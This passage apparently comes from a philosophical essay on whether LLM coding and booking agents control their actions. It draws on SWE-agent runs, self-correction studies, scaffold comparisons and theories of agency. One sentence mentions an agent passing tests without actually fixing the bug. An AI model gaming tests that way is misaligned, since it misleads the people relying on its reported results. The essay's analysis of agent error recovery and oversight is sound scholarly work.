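The agent first wrote that it should try to reproduce the bug. It created a test file, added one comment with each tag and ran Pylint, which again reported only the first comment.

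Next, the agent searched Pylint's code for "--notes", the name of the option that sets the tags. The search failed because the search program treated the two hyphens as the start of one of its own options. The agent diagnosed this correctly and wrote that it would put the search term in quotation marks. But the term was already in quotation marks, so the agent issued the same command and got the same error. On its third try, it searched for "notes" without the hyphens and found 24 matches, nine of them in one file.

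It opened that file and found the line that recognises tags. This line required a "word boundary" (a point where a letter or digit meets another kind of character) after each tag. There is no such point between "???" and the colon that follows it. The agent changed the line so that any punctuation or space could follow a tag. It then ran Pylint on its test file again, saw both warnings, deleted the test file and submitted the repair.

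The repair passed the project's tests. Pylint's maintainers had fixed the bug by allowing only a colon, a space or the end of the text after a tag. Yang and colleagues note that the agent's looser version might have side effects that the tests do not catch.

In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define agents as things that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt how they act. The Pylint agent did this when it changed its search term, but it had an error message to work from. Using an error message, noticing an unreported mistake and dropping an approach that cannot work are different abilities, and an agent might be good at one and poor at the others.

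### Responding to an error message

SWE-agent's scaffold checks every edit for mistakes such as a missing bracket or wrong indentation. If it finds one, it discards the edit, shows the agent the error and prompts it to try again. The agent solved 18 per cent of a set of 300 tasks with this check and 15 per cent without it.

The agent made at least one failed edit in 1,185 of a larger set of 2,294 tasks. An edit attempt had a 90.5 per cent chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2 per cent after one failure. On average, the agent failed about twice in a row before recovering, and between five and six times before turning to something else when it did not recover.

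Failure itself may make the agent worse, because its failed edits stay in the text it reads and language models tend to imitate that text. The models that Kwon and colleagues tested copied their earlier attempts even when those attempts had earned low rewards. A simpler possible explanation for the drop from 90.5 to 57.2 per cent is that difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time, so the edits that have already failed once are a harder group. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the model the same edit with and without the record of its failures.

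It is also unclear how much an agent learns from the content of an error message. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) discusses agents that translate questions into database queries. For these agents, the database's raw error messages work about as well as more detailed feedback, and recovery depends on detecting the failure and trying again. Some recoveries may therefore involve little diagnosis. Diagnosis also doesn't ensure recovery, since the agent in the Pylint search understood the error and still repeated it.

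Sometimes the scaffold handles part of the recovery. *Same Error, Different Recovery* lists several examples, including a plug-in for Google's agent software that retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance on what went wrong. The recovery rate of such a system measures the model and the scaffold together.

### Noticing a mistake that nothing has reported

In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that language models struggled to correct their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, and that their attempts sometimes made the answers worse.

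A model that leaves a mistake alone may not know any better, or it may fail to use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these possibilities by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the wrong answer was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model had to continue from there. Tsui measured the difference as follows:

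blind spot = 1 − (success rate after its own error ÷ success rate after the user's error)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error is the user's, but in only 28 when the same error is its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 models that had not been trained to reason at length, so these models often failed to correct errors they could recognise.

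When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3 per cent on average. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this to training data. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning data contains no words like "wait" or "however", whereas the typical example written by a reasoning model contains dozens. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples written by a reasoning model reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. The model got better at correcting mathematical errors even though nearly all of those examples were about other subjects. Huang and colleagues' 2023 finding therefore seems to have resulted partly from how people trained models at the time.

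But Tsui planted these errors. When Tsui presented models with their own uncorrected mistakes as if the user had made them, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share they knew enough to catch. The result is still a reason to doubt that an agent would find most of its mistakes just by rereading its work.

An agent has more evidence to work with than a model that rereads an answer, because it can see what its actions have done. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop programs. In one case, an agent tried to enter "SEA" as the departure airport on an airline's website but typed it into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake at the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later.

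The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 51.7 per cent. Three models attempted the same desktop tasks. On the tasks where all three made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8 per cent of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4 per cent. The typical recovery on desktop tasks took two steps, but one took 78. These models are all older than the best models of late 2026, which may well do better.

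After recovering from one error, an agent recovered from a later error of the same type 76.0 per cent of the time, but from one of a different type only 47.5 per cent of the time. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked before. That would be learning within an episode, which some theories require of an agent. However, an agent that has fixed an error was already able to fix it, so it would probably do well on a second error of the same type even if it had learned nothing from the first.

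In 172 of the 725 recoveries, nothing in the record showed the agent recognising its error. Duan and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps switching between two product pages, although it already has the information it needs, and then chooses the right product. If the agent would have moved on eventually anyway, its recovery resembles that of the room with the constant heater, which warmed up again after somebody shut the window, and perhaps nothing in the agent corrected the error.

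### Dropping an approach that is not working

In another published run, the agent had to find the code that defines derivatives in SymPy, a program for doing algebra. It guessed a file name that did not exist, tried a keyword that matched more than 182 files, guessed two more file names and finally searched for the exact phrase "class Derivative", which led it to the right line. Up to that point, it had changed its method whenever one failed. But it then scrolled through the file of over 3,000 lines until it had used up its four-dollar budget, and it never submitted a repair. The fix depended on a property that derivatives inherit from code in another file, so reading on was unlikely to help.

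Yang and colleagues found the same tendency more widely. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21. When its first approach failed, the agent mostly kept making small edits in the same place, even with 20 or more steps left to try something else. The team had a language model classify 248 failed runs, and it attributed 23.4 per cent of them to repeated failed edits.

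These figures describe failed runs, which may simply have involved harder tasks. An experiment with the search command is better evidence, because only the command changed. In one version, search results appeared one at a time, and the agent tended to go through all of them. It solved 12.0 per cent of the 300 tasks with this version, 18.0 per cent with a version that listed the results together, and 15.7 per cent with no special search command. The difference between 12.0 and 15.7 per cent is only 11 tasks, but it suggests that the agent did worse with the one-at-a-time version than it would have done with no special search command.

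An agent that corrects every error it meets may still be following a plan that won't work, and a single uncorrected error can be enough to spoil the result. In the records that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60.0 per cent of tasks when they recovered from all their errors, 18.0 per cent when they recovered from only some, and 20.6 per cent when they recovered from none.

Most benchmarks count only solved tasks, so they give an agent no credit for stopping. *Same Error, Different Recovery* mentions a benchmark, Bench2Robust, that includes cases in which the agent should recognise that it can no longer reach the goal. A good test needs both solvable and unsolvable tasks, because a test with only unsolvable ones would reward an agent that gave up at the first difficulty.

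### How often the same task succeeds

Recovery matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps, and any uncorrected mistake makes the task fail. If it never corrects its mistakes, it will complete a 200-step task only 13 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). If it corrects nine out of ten, it will succeed 82 per cent of the time (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82).

Even so, one success does not show control in Shepherd's sense. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on the same 300 tasks. Its success rate stayed between 17.3 and 18.7 per cent, but it did not solve the same tasks each time. Across the six runs, it solved 98 of the 300 tasks, or 32.7 per cent, at least once.

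The team also reports the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in one, two, three, four or five runs. From these scores, one can work out how often it solved each task. The figure for five runs is 31.33 per cent, or 94 tasks, so leaving out one run at random loses four of the 98 tasks on average. A task that the agent solved only once has a one in six chance of dropping out in this way. There must therefore have been 24 such tasks, and the other scores give the rest:

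| Runs in which the agent solved the task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 202 |
| One | 24 |
| Two | 15 |
| Three | 19 |
| Four | 8 |
| Five | 12 |
| All six | 20 |

The agent's score is thus 32.7 per cent if one success is enough, 17.9 per cent on average, and 6.7 per cent if every run has to succeed. By Shepherd's measure, it had considerable control over a few of these repairs and little or none over most. In the 24 tasks it solved only once, the successful run may have been more like Frankie's home run than a skilled repair.

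An average success rate can hide this unevenness. If an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task, and each try is independent, it will succeed eight times in a row on a given task only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸ = 0.43). Another agent might always solve nine tasks out of ten and never solve the tenth. Its average is also 90 per cent, but it will succeed eight times in a row on 90 per cent of tasks. This difference matters a great deal to a user who needs the same job done every day.

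Repeated runs measure only part of flexible repeatability, because every run starts with the same request and the same code. Researchers could vary the circumstances by rewording the request, renaming files or disabling a tool the agent usually relies on. An agent that solved a task in all six runs might fail after a change that a human programmer would hardly notice.

### Does the written plan cause the next step?

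A coding agent's written thoughts are the obvious candidates for plan-states. In the Pylint run, the agent wrote that it would create a file with the two comments and then run Pylint to reproduce the bug. This thought includes the behaviour, order and goal that Brand's model requires, and the agent carried it out in its next three commands. SWE-agent also keeps earlier thoughts in the model's input, so a plan can in principle guide the agent many steps later.

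But the agent might have followed the same routine of three commands whatever it had written in its thought. In 156 of the 286 runs in which SWE-agent solved a task from the larger set, it began by creating a file, editing it and running it. The scaffold also normally started by showing the model an example of a solved task.

The agent announced a change to its search and then repeated the search unchanged. Its thought may still have caused the command, since the thought was to put the search term in quotation marks and the command did so. The agent was mistaken about what it had done the first time, so the episode is also consistent with a plan that failed because it rested on a false belief.

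Better evidence comes from experiments that alter the text. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence naming a different move into the grid-world model's reasoning, the model usually switched to that move. Tsui's experiment with "Wait" also shows that a word in a model's own reply can change what it does next, but since "Wait" does not describe an action, it seems to work as a trigger rather than a plan.

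Besides the text a model writes, its internal activity can affect whether it corrects an error. In two small models, Tsui changed the internal activity that distinguishes errors in the user's message from errors in the model's own reply. Shifting it towards the pattern for a user's error made the models correct more of their own errors, although the text stayed the same. Adding "Wait" hardly affected this activity, so corrections seem to arise in at least two separate ways. The recoveries without visible recognition also suggest that an agent can sometimes correct itself without first writing down what went wrong.

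None of these experiments shows whether a plan can keep an agent's actions coordinated over a long run. Researchers could test this by changing a coding agent's plan at, say, the fifth step and checking whether the commands at the tenth and twentieth steps follow the new plan. Okcu and colleagues' results make it likely that the very next command would. It is less certain that later commands would, and the answer may differ between routine steps and steps where the agent has to work something out.

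### Where the likeness to human guidance ends

The Pylint agent compensated for a failed search by finding the code another way. In this respect it did better than the autopilot on flight 006. It also comes much closer to meeting Bennett's condition for talk of goals, because its single goal unites its responses to many different kinds of output. Even without knowing which search would work, one could predict that the agent would find the code.

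The agent has more difficulty meeting Frankfurt's requirement that the correction be independent of the disturbance. The model that made a mistake usually has to correct it, and a misunderstanding that caused the mistake can also spoil the correction. The agent that repeated its search had misremembered its first command, and no part of it had a more accurate record to compare with that memory, although the command was still in the text. People have the same trouble when they proofread their own writing. An error message from a separate program restores some of the independence, which may be one reason agents do better with such messages.

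The agent also has to be able to intervene, which depends on what it can detect. About half of the failed runs that Yang and colleagues classified ended with a repair that was wrong or too narrow. The agent could have kept editing, but it may have had no sign that the repair had failed. The captain of flight 006 was in a similar position before he noticed that the plane was banking. Running tests extends the agent's guidance to whatever the tests cover, unless the agent passes them without fixing the bug.

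The agent selects among options. At most steps, it could search for something else, open another file or start editing, and its thoughts often include a reason for the choice. For example, it opened one file first because that file had the most matches. This is the structure Wu describes, with the task and the search results as biases. But it is selection in Wu's full sense only if the model has mental states.

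The comparison with Buehler's executive system is more mixed. The task, the error messages and the contents of files all reach the same model, which takes them all into account when it issues each command. The agent therefore integrates information far more than the autopilot or Swift does.

Other executive functions are weaker or belong to a different part of the system. SWE-agent's scaffold partly serves as working memory by shortening all but the last five outputs to a single line each. The agent solved 18 per cent of the 300 tasks with this scaffold, compared with 15 per cent when the scaffold kept every output in full. But the scaffold shortens old outputs even if the agent still needs them. According to *Agential capacities*, the executive system can also abandon a strategy that isn't working, as when the birder stops searching the treetops. SWE-agent was worst at this, and kept paging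 through search results and scrolling until its money ran out.

Buehler does not claim that guidance requires any of these functions, and people also persist with hopeless plans. SWE-agent could therefore have been guiding its repairs despite these lapses, but they suggest that its guidance was strongest over the next few steps and weakest over the whole task.

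## Model, surrounding program and user: whose control it is

Some of the control in SWE-agent's repairs came from its scaffold rather than the model. The user also contributed by specifying the task.

### Who does what in one booking

Suppose a user in London types, "Book me a weekend in Lisbon for under £500." The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, puts this request in a prompt with a description of the available tools. The model writes a command to search for flights. The scaffold runs the search, tries again when an airline's website fails to respond, and returns a list of flights. The model picks one for £210, works out that this leaves £145 a night for two hotel nights, and searches for a hotel.

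| Part | What it does in the booking |
|---|---|
| User | Sets the destination and budget, approves or refuses each payment |
| Model | Reads the results, proposes each search and booking, may declare the task finished |
| Scaffold | Writes the prompt, stores the record, runs the tools, retries failures, blocks forbidden payments, stops the run after a fixed number of steps |

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language-model agent as a learned model that makes proposals and an engineered program that turns them into effects. The paper names the boundary between the two after Descartes's division of mind from body, but only as a label for a design. It calls control "exogenous" where the program handles functions such as memory, permissions and stopping, and "endogenous" where the model handles them.

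Either the model or the scaffold could keep spending within budget. In one system, the model keeps a running total and looks for a cheaper hotel when the total gets too high. In another, the model ignores prices, but the scaffold refuses any payment that would bring the total to £500 or more, and the model keeps proposing hotels until the scaffold allows one. Both systems stay within budget every time, so their success rates are identical. One could tell them apart by removing the scaffold's check and seeing whether spending rises.

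*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests how well four models follow banking conduct rules in five scaffolds. One Qwen model handled 93.6 per cent of cases correctly when the scaffold included a reviewer, but 82.1 per cent when the model could reach the rules only by searching for them. The choice of scaffold made no detectable difference for one DeepSeek model. So the Qwen model's compliance seems to have depended partly on its scaffold, and much more than the DeepSeek model's did.

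### Changing one part at a time

If the user lowers the budget to £400, a working system looks for something cheaper. Her instruction affects the system much as a dial affects a thermostat, but it would affect a human travel agent the same way, so this doesn't show that she controls the individual steps. She still has some guidance in Frankfurt's sense, because she can refuse a payment. But like the captain of flight 006, she can correct only what she can detect, and she can't tell from a request to approve a £210 flight that the model overlooked one for £90.

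Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, varied the other two parts by running seven models in three programming scaffolds. They also repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. The table gives their results for 45 hard tasks. An overlap of 1 would mean that two runs edited exactly the same files.

| What differed between two runs | Tasks with a different outcome | Overlap in edited files |
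|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 0.80 |
| Scaffold | 13% | 0.79 |
| Model | 26% | 0.74 |

The outcomes are weak evidence about control, because a less able model will fail more tasks whatever is steering. The overlap is more relevant because it concerns where the work went. Changing the model altered the overlap more than changing the scaffold did. The task itself probably mattered most. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the task accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in success, the model for 2.7 per cent and the scaffold for 0.3 per cent.

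The comparison suggests that the model has more influence than the scaffold on the direction of the work. It does not show that scaffolds contribute almost nothing. All of these scaffolds run commands and keep a record, which the model needs to get far, and comparing them cannot reveal the effect of what they share.

Sometimes a detail of the scaffold determines the outcome. One of Liu and Han's scaffolds did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. In one model's attempts at a larger set of tasks, 34 ended because of this limit rather than because the model chose to stop, and 33 of them failed.

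Larger differences also occur. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92.3 per cent of the time in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, but 69.8 per cent in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point. Training may partly explain this, since *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that developers reportedly optimise some models, including Claude, for particular scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another.

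*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and denies that a model alone is an agent. Read strictly, the formula implies that every update to the scaffold creates a new agent, and popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day. The formula makes more sense as a description of how to build an agent than as a test of whether it is still the same agent after an update.

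### Whether there is one agent to be in control

In *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) see a deeper problem with identity. (This is Michael Bennett, not the Jonathan Bennett who wrote about thermostats.) They argue that we must be able to tell an agent from its surroundings and recognise it as the same agent, both within and across sessions, and that its descriptions and actions must be reasonably consistent.

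They think language models undermine all of this. A model keeps no record between calls, its outputs vary at random and can change greatly with small changes in wording, and it interacts with the world only through text. A scaffold's memory helps, but it reaches the model only as more text. If a summary of the booking so far leaves out "no overnight flights", the model may reverse a decision it made ten steps earlier. Two booking agents can also share one model and part of a memory store, which makes it unclear whether they are two agents or one.

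Perrier and Bennett admit that people and corporations vary too, but answer that a person persists however anyone describes her, and that a corporation persists through reliable legal practices. The corporation example seems to help their opponents, because if records and rules outside any employee's head can keep a corporation in existence for a century, a scaffold's records could presumably keep a booking agent in existence for twenty minutes. The agent does not need to exist next week to guide one booking, and it can be fairly clear what is steering a particular run even when the boundary between two agents is vague.

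In Liu and Han's repeated runs, an unchanged model in an unchanged scaffold got a different result on 13 per cent of the hard tasks. By Shepherd's standard, this instability limits the system's control over those tasks. It does not show that a different agent was acting the second time, since a person who attempts something difficult twice may also succeed only once.

### Human subsystems and tools

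*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* finds a different weakness in how the parts are connected. In a brain, fast circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem stabilise posture while slower ones select among actions, and the layers constantly influence one another. In a language-model agent, the model receives information about the scaffold's state only as text. If the scaffold will stop the booking after 50 steps, the model can plan for the limit only if the prompt includes it.

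The best reply is that people also control what they do through parts and tools they do not control in detail. Someone who books her own trip does not direct the reflexes that keep her upright or choose which memories come to mind. She relies on a calendar and on a bank that may refuse her payment, yet nobody would say that the bank booked the trip. So a model's dependence on the surrounding program does not by itself show that the model lacks control.

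The paper anticipates part of this reply. A person's external aids, such as notebooks and calculators, are usually peripheral, whereas a scaffold may take over memory, the selection of actions and the decision to stop. This difference is real, but scaffold designs vary widely. A model that writes its own notes, abandons a fruitless search and decides when the task is finished does much of what Buehler attributes to a person's executive system. If the scaffold instead sets the order of steps, such as booking flights, then hotels, then paying, and calls the model only to fill in the details of each step, the model steers very little.

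Giving the model more control does not always improve results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects reported scores on software repairs. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o solved 23.2 per cent with SWE-agent, where the model chooses each step, and 38.8 per cent with Agentless, where a program fixes the order of the steps. The scores come from separate reports, so other differences may have contributed to the gap. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores in three scaffolds ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent.

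### Sampling and reasons

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that a language model chooses anything, even when it proposes every step. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a program then usually draws one at random. Suppose that, in the booking, the model gives one hotel's name a probability of 70 per cent and another's 30 per cent. If the program draws the less likely name, Keshet would say that the model has not chosen that hotel, because random variation in outputs does not make anyone their author.

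His conclusion is about moral responsibility, which he argues requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent must be able to regard its actions as its own, and its states must mean something to it, whereas a thermometer's reading means nothing to the thermometer. He thinks language models meet neither condition.

Keshet is right about the draw, but a reason can affect the probabilities from which the program draws. If the second hotel raises its price by £100 and its probability of being chosen falls from 30 per cent to 1 per cent, the price has changed what the model is likely to do. Keshet's argument also does not really depend on sampling, because engineers can remove the randomness by making the program always take the most probable token, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

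Keshet's objection depends on the claim that statistical patterns, rather than reasons, govern the outputs. But the two need not exclude each other. A traveller may choose a hotel because it is cheaper, even though a description of her neurons would not include prices. Keshet can answer that the traveller understands the price and recognises it as a reason, and that a shift in probabilities does not show that the model does. He may be right, but then his objection concerns understanding and responsibility. Guidance does not require responsibility, since Frankfurt's spider guides its legs without being responsible for anything.

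### Living things and individual histories

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, require something else, which even a bacterium has. They set three conditions for being an autonomous agent:

- It produces or sustains itself.
- Its own needs set the standards by which its behaviour succeeds or fails.
- It is the source of its interaction with its surroundings, and does not merely respond to them.

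A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. A language model does not make or maintain itself, its goals come from training and from users, and it mostly reacts to prompts. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that a philosopher who equates the mind with information processing could easily count it as an agent. They call it an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks", which performs tasks shaped by human purposes but has no purpose itself. On this view, the user is the only agent in the booking.

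Their example of a hospital patient suggests a reply. When a nurse attends to a patient's needs, the patient is not acting, because he is not the source of what happens. Of their three conditions, being the source is the closest to guidance, and it is the only one they think language models partly meet. They say that tools, memory and planning make the model more of a source. They compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and uses notes and photographs to regain his agency. If notes can do that for him, needing notes cannot disqualify a model. They would point out that he is alive and has concerns of his own, but that returns to Jonas's question of what is at stake for a machine.

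Barandiaran and Almendros also describe a way of working that makes it harder to separate the user's control from the model's. Suppose the user writes her itinerary in a program that keeps completing her sentences, and she accepts most of the suggestions. She regards the finished plan as hers, although she did not form all of it. They call this "midtended" agency, because the intention develops partly between the person and the machine. If they are right, we may be unable to say whether a stop in Porto was her idea.

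*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) proposes a theory in which three things shape what an agent does: the history it can draw on, its repertoire of ways to act, and its environment. The agent's actions change all three, and it can form new goals as it acts. It does not have to be alive or conscious. A bacterium does not qualify as an agent in this theory, because its reactions depend on the kind of organism it is and not on what it has learned as an individual.

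Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that existing language-model systems fell short, but that a combination of two might succeed. The first was a simulated town in which ChatGPT controlled characters who stored their experiences and used them to plan each day. When one character organised a Valentine's party, those who accepted an invitation changed their plans. The second was Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to search the web, read manuals, write code and run laboratory equipment, but started afresh after every experiment. They suggested giving a system like Coscientist a lasting memory and the ability to make new tools, and thought such systems might exist by the time their paper appeared. A booking assistant would come close to this if it remembered that its user hates early flights, wrote itself a program to compare rail fares, and began looking out for cheap night trains.

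A scaffold selects which memories reach the model, but people do not choose what they remember either. It is less clear that the agents meet the requirement of new goals, since a character who plans to attend a party may only be acting out the sociable personality that the researchers gave it. An assistant making its first booking might also steer just as well as one with a year of memories, so the theory seems to identify what makes an agent an individual rather than what puts it in control.

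### Training on the consequences of actions

Training on prediction alone does not produce an agent, though Butlin noted that the reason is easy to miss. When a model is in use, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so choosing words for their effects would be useful, but training on prediction gives it no chance to learn how. A model that considered possible later words only to predict the next one better would still not be an agent.

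Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps gives models the chance to learn actions because of their later effects. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, lists reinforcement-learning methods for using search engines, websites and other tools. Suppose a model practises on simulated bookings and is rewarded for finishing under budget. Checking the baggage fee brings no reward by itself, but trips on which the model checks it go over budget less often, so training strengthens the habit of checking. The model has then learned to check the fee because of what checking leads to, and Butlin's conditions support calling it an agent. This kind of training does not fit Keshet's account, in which models learn only from existing text and sampling begins after training, because the reward depends on outputs the model has sampled.

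Reinforcement learning from people's ratings of single replies is a harder case because the verdict depends on what counts as one output. If the whole reply is one output, the model resembles the programs that learn which lever gives the most reward, most of which Butlin excludes. If each word is an output, the model seems to qualify, because earlier words affect later inputs and the rating applies to the whole sequence. Tasks with tools largely avoid this problem because new information arrives from outside between commands.

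*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) provides separate evidence that "next-word predictor" is no longer a good description of models tuned on human feedback. These models predicted text worse than the models they were made from, even on the kind of conversation the tuning was meant to improve. This shows that tuning changed what they do, but not that it made them agents, since training on any narrow task might also make a model predict worse.

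Butlin's account also bears on whether the model or the scaffold is the agent. The optimizer changes the model's weights but not the scaffold, so the scaffold is part of the environment in which the model learns to act. If engineers rewrite the scaffold after a run of bad bookings, it is the engineers who have learned. The scaffold can still be an important part of the model's environment. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a project in which reinforcement learning improved the same model by 0.6 points in one scaffold and 22.6 in another.

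Training can also move control from the scaffold into the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that reinforcement learning on tasks with tools will lead models to absorb rules for stopping and recovering that engineers once wrote into scaffolds. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports small experiments in which researchers trained a student model to reproduce the combined behaviour of a model and its scaffold. A student no larger than the original model could match one of the simpler combinations.

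Oddly, on Butlin's account, if the student learned only by imitation, it is no more an agent than the Breakout imitator, although it now does by itself what the model and scaffold did together. His account explains how a system came to behave as it does, but that history does not always show where the control is now. If such a student began to book trips over budget, engineers would have to retrain it or add a new check, because the old scaffold's rule would no longer be there to adjust.

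## How the verdicts compare across the cases

The table below applies six theories to ten of the systems. "Disputed" means the evidence is missing or people who accept the theory could reasonably disagree about how it applies.

Some columns cover only part of a theory. Shepherd's omits his requirement that a plan-state belong to the agent, because Frankfurt's column already covers ownership. Wu's covers only the structure of selection, not whether the inputs are mental states. Buehler never proposed the executive system as a test for machines, so his column records whether anything in a given system coordinates most of its parts in light of a goal.

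| System | Frankfurt | Shepherd | Buehler | Wu | Cybernetic teleology | Butlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Disputed: compensates, but ownership unclear | Disputed: set-point gives only a result | Disputed: only one loop | Not met: one response to each reading | Met: room temperature corrects it | Not met: never learned |
| Autopilot on flight 006 | Disputed: loops barely connected | Met: could follow stored waypoints | Not met: nothing weighed altitude against speed | Disputed: crew chose most modes | Met: errors in heading and altitude correct it | Not met: engineers fixed its responses |
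| Homing torpedo | Disputed: compensates, but ownership unclear | Not met: no state represents what to do | Disputed: only one loop | Disputed: fixed rule favours the louder noise | Met: noise from the target steers it | Not met: engineers fixed its responses |
| Swift's policy | Disputed: only one part of the drone | Disputed: nobody has found a plan in it | Not met: cannot direct the gate detector | Met: could usually turn earlier or later | Met: the gate's position corrects it | Met: learned from later rewards |
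| Frozen DQN | Disputed: some credit the optimizer | Disputed: values moves, not sequences | Disputed: few separate parts | Met: several moves open | Met: each new frame corrects it | Met: learned from later rewards |
| DQN's imitator | Disputed: compensates, but ownership unclear | Disputed: may not value moves at all | Disputed: few separate parts | Met: several moves open | Met: each new frame corrects it | Not met: learned only by copying |
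| CoinRun policy | Disputed: some credit the optimizer | Disputed: nobody has found a plan in it | Disputed: few separate parts | Met: several moves open | Disputed: "further right" has no end point | Met: learned from later rewards |
| Sokoban network | Disputed: some credit the optimizer | Met: editing its routes changes its moves | Disputed: few separate parts | Met: replaces blocked routes | Met: positions of the boxes correct it | Met: learned from later rewards |
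| Grid-world language model | Disputed: a program carries out its moves | Met: editing its reasoning changes its moves | Disputed: a useless key distracted it | Met: up to four moves open | Met: each new map corrects it | Disputed: depends on its training |
| SWE-agent | Disputed: its mistakes can spoil its corrections | Disputed: reliable on few tasks | Disputed: integrates well, but clings to failing plans | Met: often gives a reason for its choice | Met: error messages correct it | Disputed: depends on what counts as one output |

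All ten systems compensate for some disturbances, so every verdict in Frankfurt's column depends on ownership. His examples of the spider and the pupil do not show how to decide ownership for a machine.

The Sokoban network has four cells marked "met" and SWE-agent has two, largely because researchers have edited the network's stored routes and know how it learned. They know much less about the language model inside SWE-agent, so it would be a mistake to rank the systems by these counts.

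### History and representation

The frozen DQN and its imitator make the same move on every screen, so only a theory that takes history into account has to treat them differently. Butlin takes it into account because he thinks the right kind of history sets standards of success. A glacier interacts with its surroundings, but there is no standard by which it does so well or badly.

The imitator does have a history of learning, but it learned to match recorded moves. Butlin's view therefore has the odd consequence that if the frozen DQN would have missed a certain ball, the imitator succeeds by missing it too.

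Requiring a system to represent its goal separates the Sokoban network, which stores routes that researchers were able to edit, from the CoinRun policy, in which no one has found a represented route. This difference matters on Shepherd's account, which requires a plan-state, but not on Butlin's. It could disappear if someone found a represented route in the CoinRun policy.

### The whole system, and how much is enough

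*Agential capacities* describes a barista reaching for a mug. He bends his torso before he extends his arm, combines what he sees with his sense of where his limbs are, and redirects his hand if the mug slides off the shelf. Theories that require this kind of coordination distinguish the autopilot, in which each loop corrected only its own error, from SWE-agent, in which one model receives all the information.

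Some philosophers treat the capacity to act as primitive, not explained by anything more basic, and define it from the start as a capacity of the whole individual. *Agential capacities* objects that they do not say how anyone could confirm that a given individual has it. This is a serious drawback when the individual is a machine, because there is no prior agreement about whether machines can act. The philosopher Tyler Burge, quoted by Wong in *Interrogating artificial agency*, offers a more helpful suggestion. He counts even certain single-celled organisms as agents, because the whole organism coordinates its behaviour from some central capacity. If a cell can do this without a nervous system, a machine does not need anything like a human executive system to do it.

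Butlin's conditions exclude both the thermostat and the autopilot, but the two differ if control comes in degrees. *Agency* (2024) offers one way to rank them. It describes action as a hierarchy of feedback systems in which higher levels set the goals of lower ones. The autopilot's outer loops set goals for its inner loops, whereas the thermostat has only one loop. However, the paper also defines agency as action aimed at goals that the agent selects, and neither device selects its highest-level goal.

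*Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) objects to thresholds more broadly, arguing that agency varies in kind and degree and that insisting on one sharp criterion gets in the way of careful thought about particular technologies. The second point may be right, but something that varies by degree can still have a threshold. Body temperature varies by degree, and doctors still draw a line for fever where it helps them decide whom to treat. This suggests that where to draw the line for agency may depend on what one wants the line for.

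### Profiles instead of a verdict

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replaces the single verdict with a profile on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** At a minimum, the system seeks or maintains certain states in many situations, so that attributing goals to it helps to predict or understand its behaviour. At a higher level, it represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and uses both to choose.
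- **Autonomy.** At a minimum, it starts behaving without being prompted. At a higher level, it relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge and can acquire new goals.
- **Effect on the world.** This is how far it can change its surroundings without human help. Changing a virtual environment counts for less than changing the physical one.
- **Planning.** This is how far ahead it can plan. The minimum is a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, which Dung takes from Butlin.
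- **Acting for reasons.** It is enough, in Dung's view, to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether there are less demanding ways.

Swift and SWE-agent both meet the minimum for goal-directedness. Swift's policy does not reach the higher level, because it is model-free. SWE-agent comes closer when it runs a program to check whether a bug remains, but this does not show that it compares the values of different outcomes.

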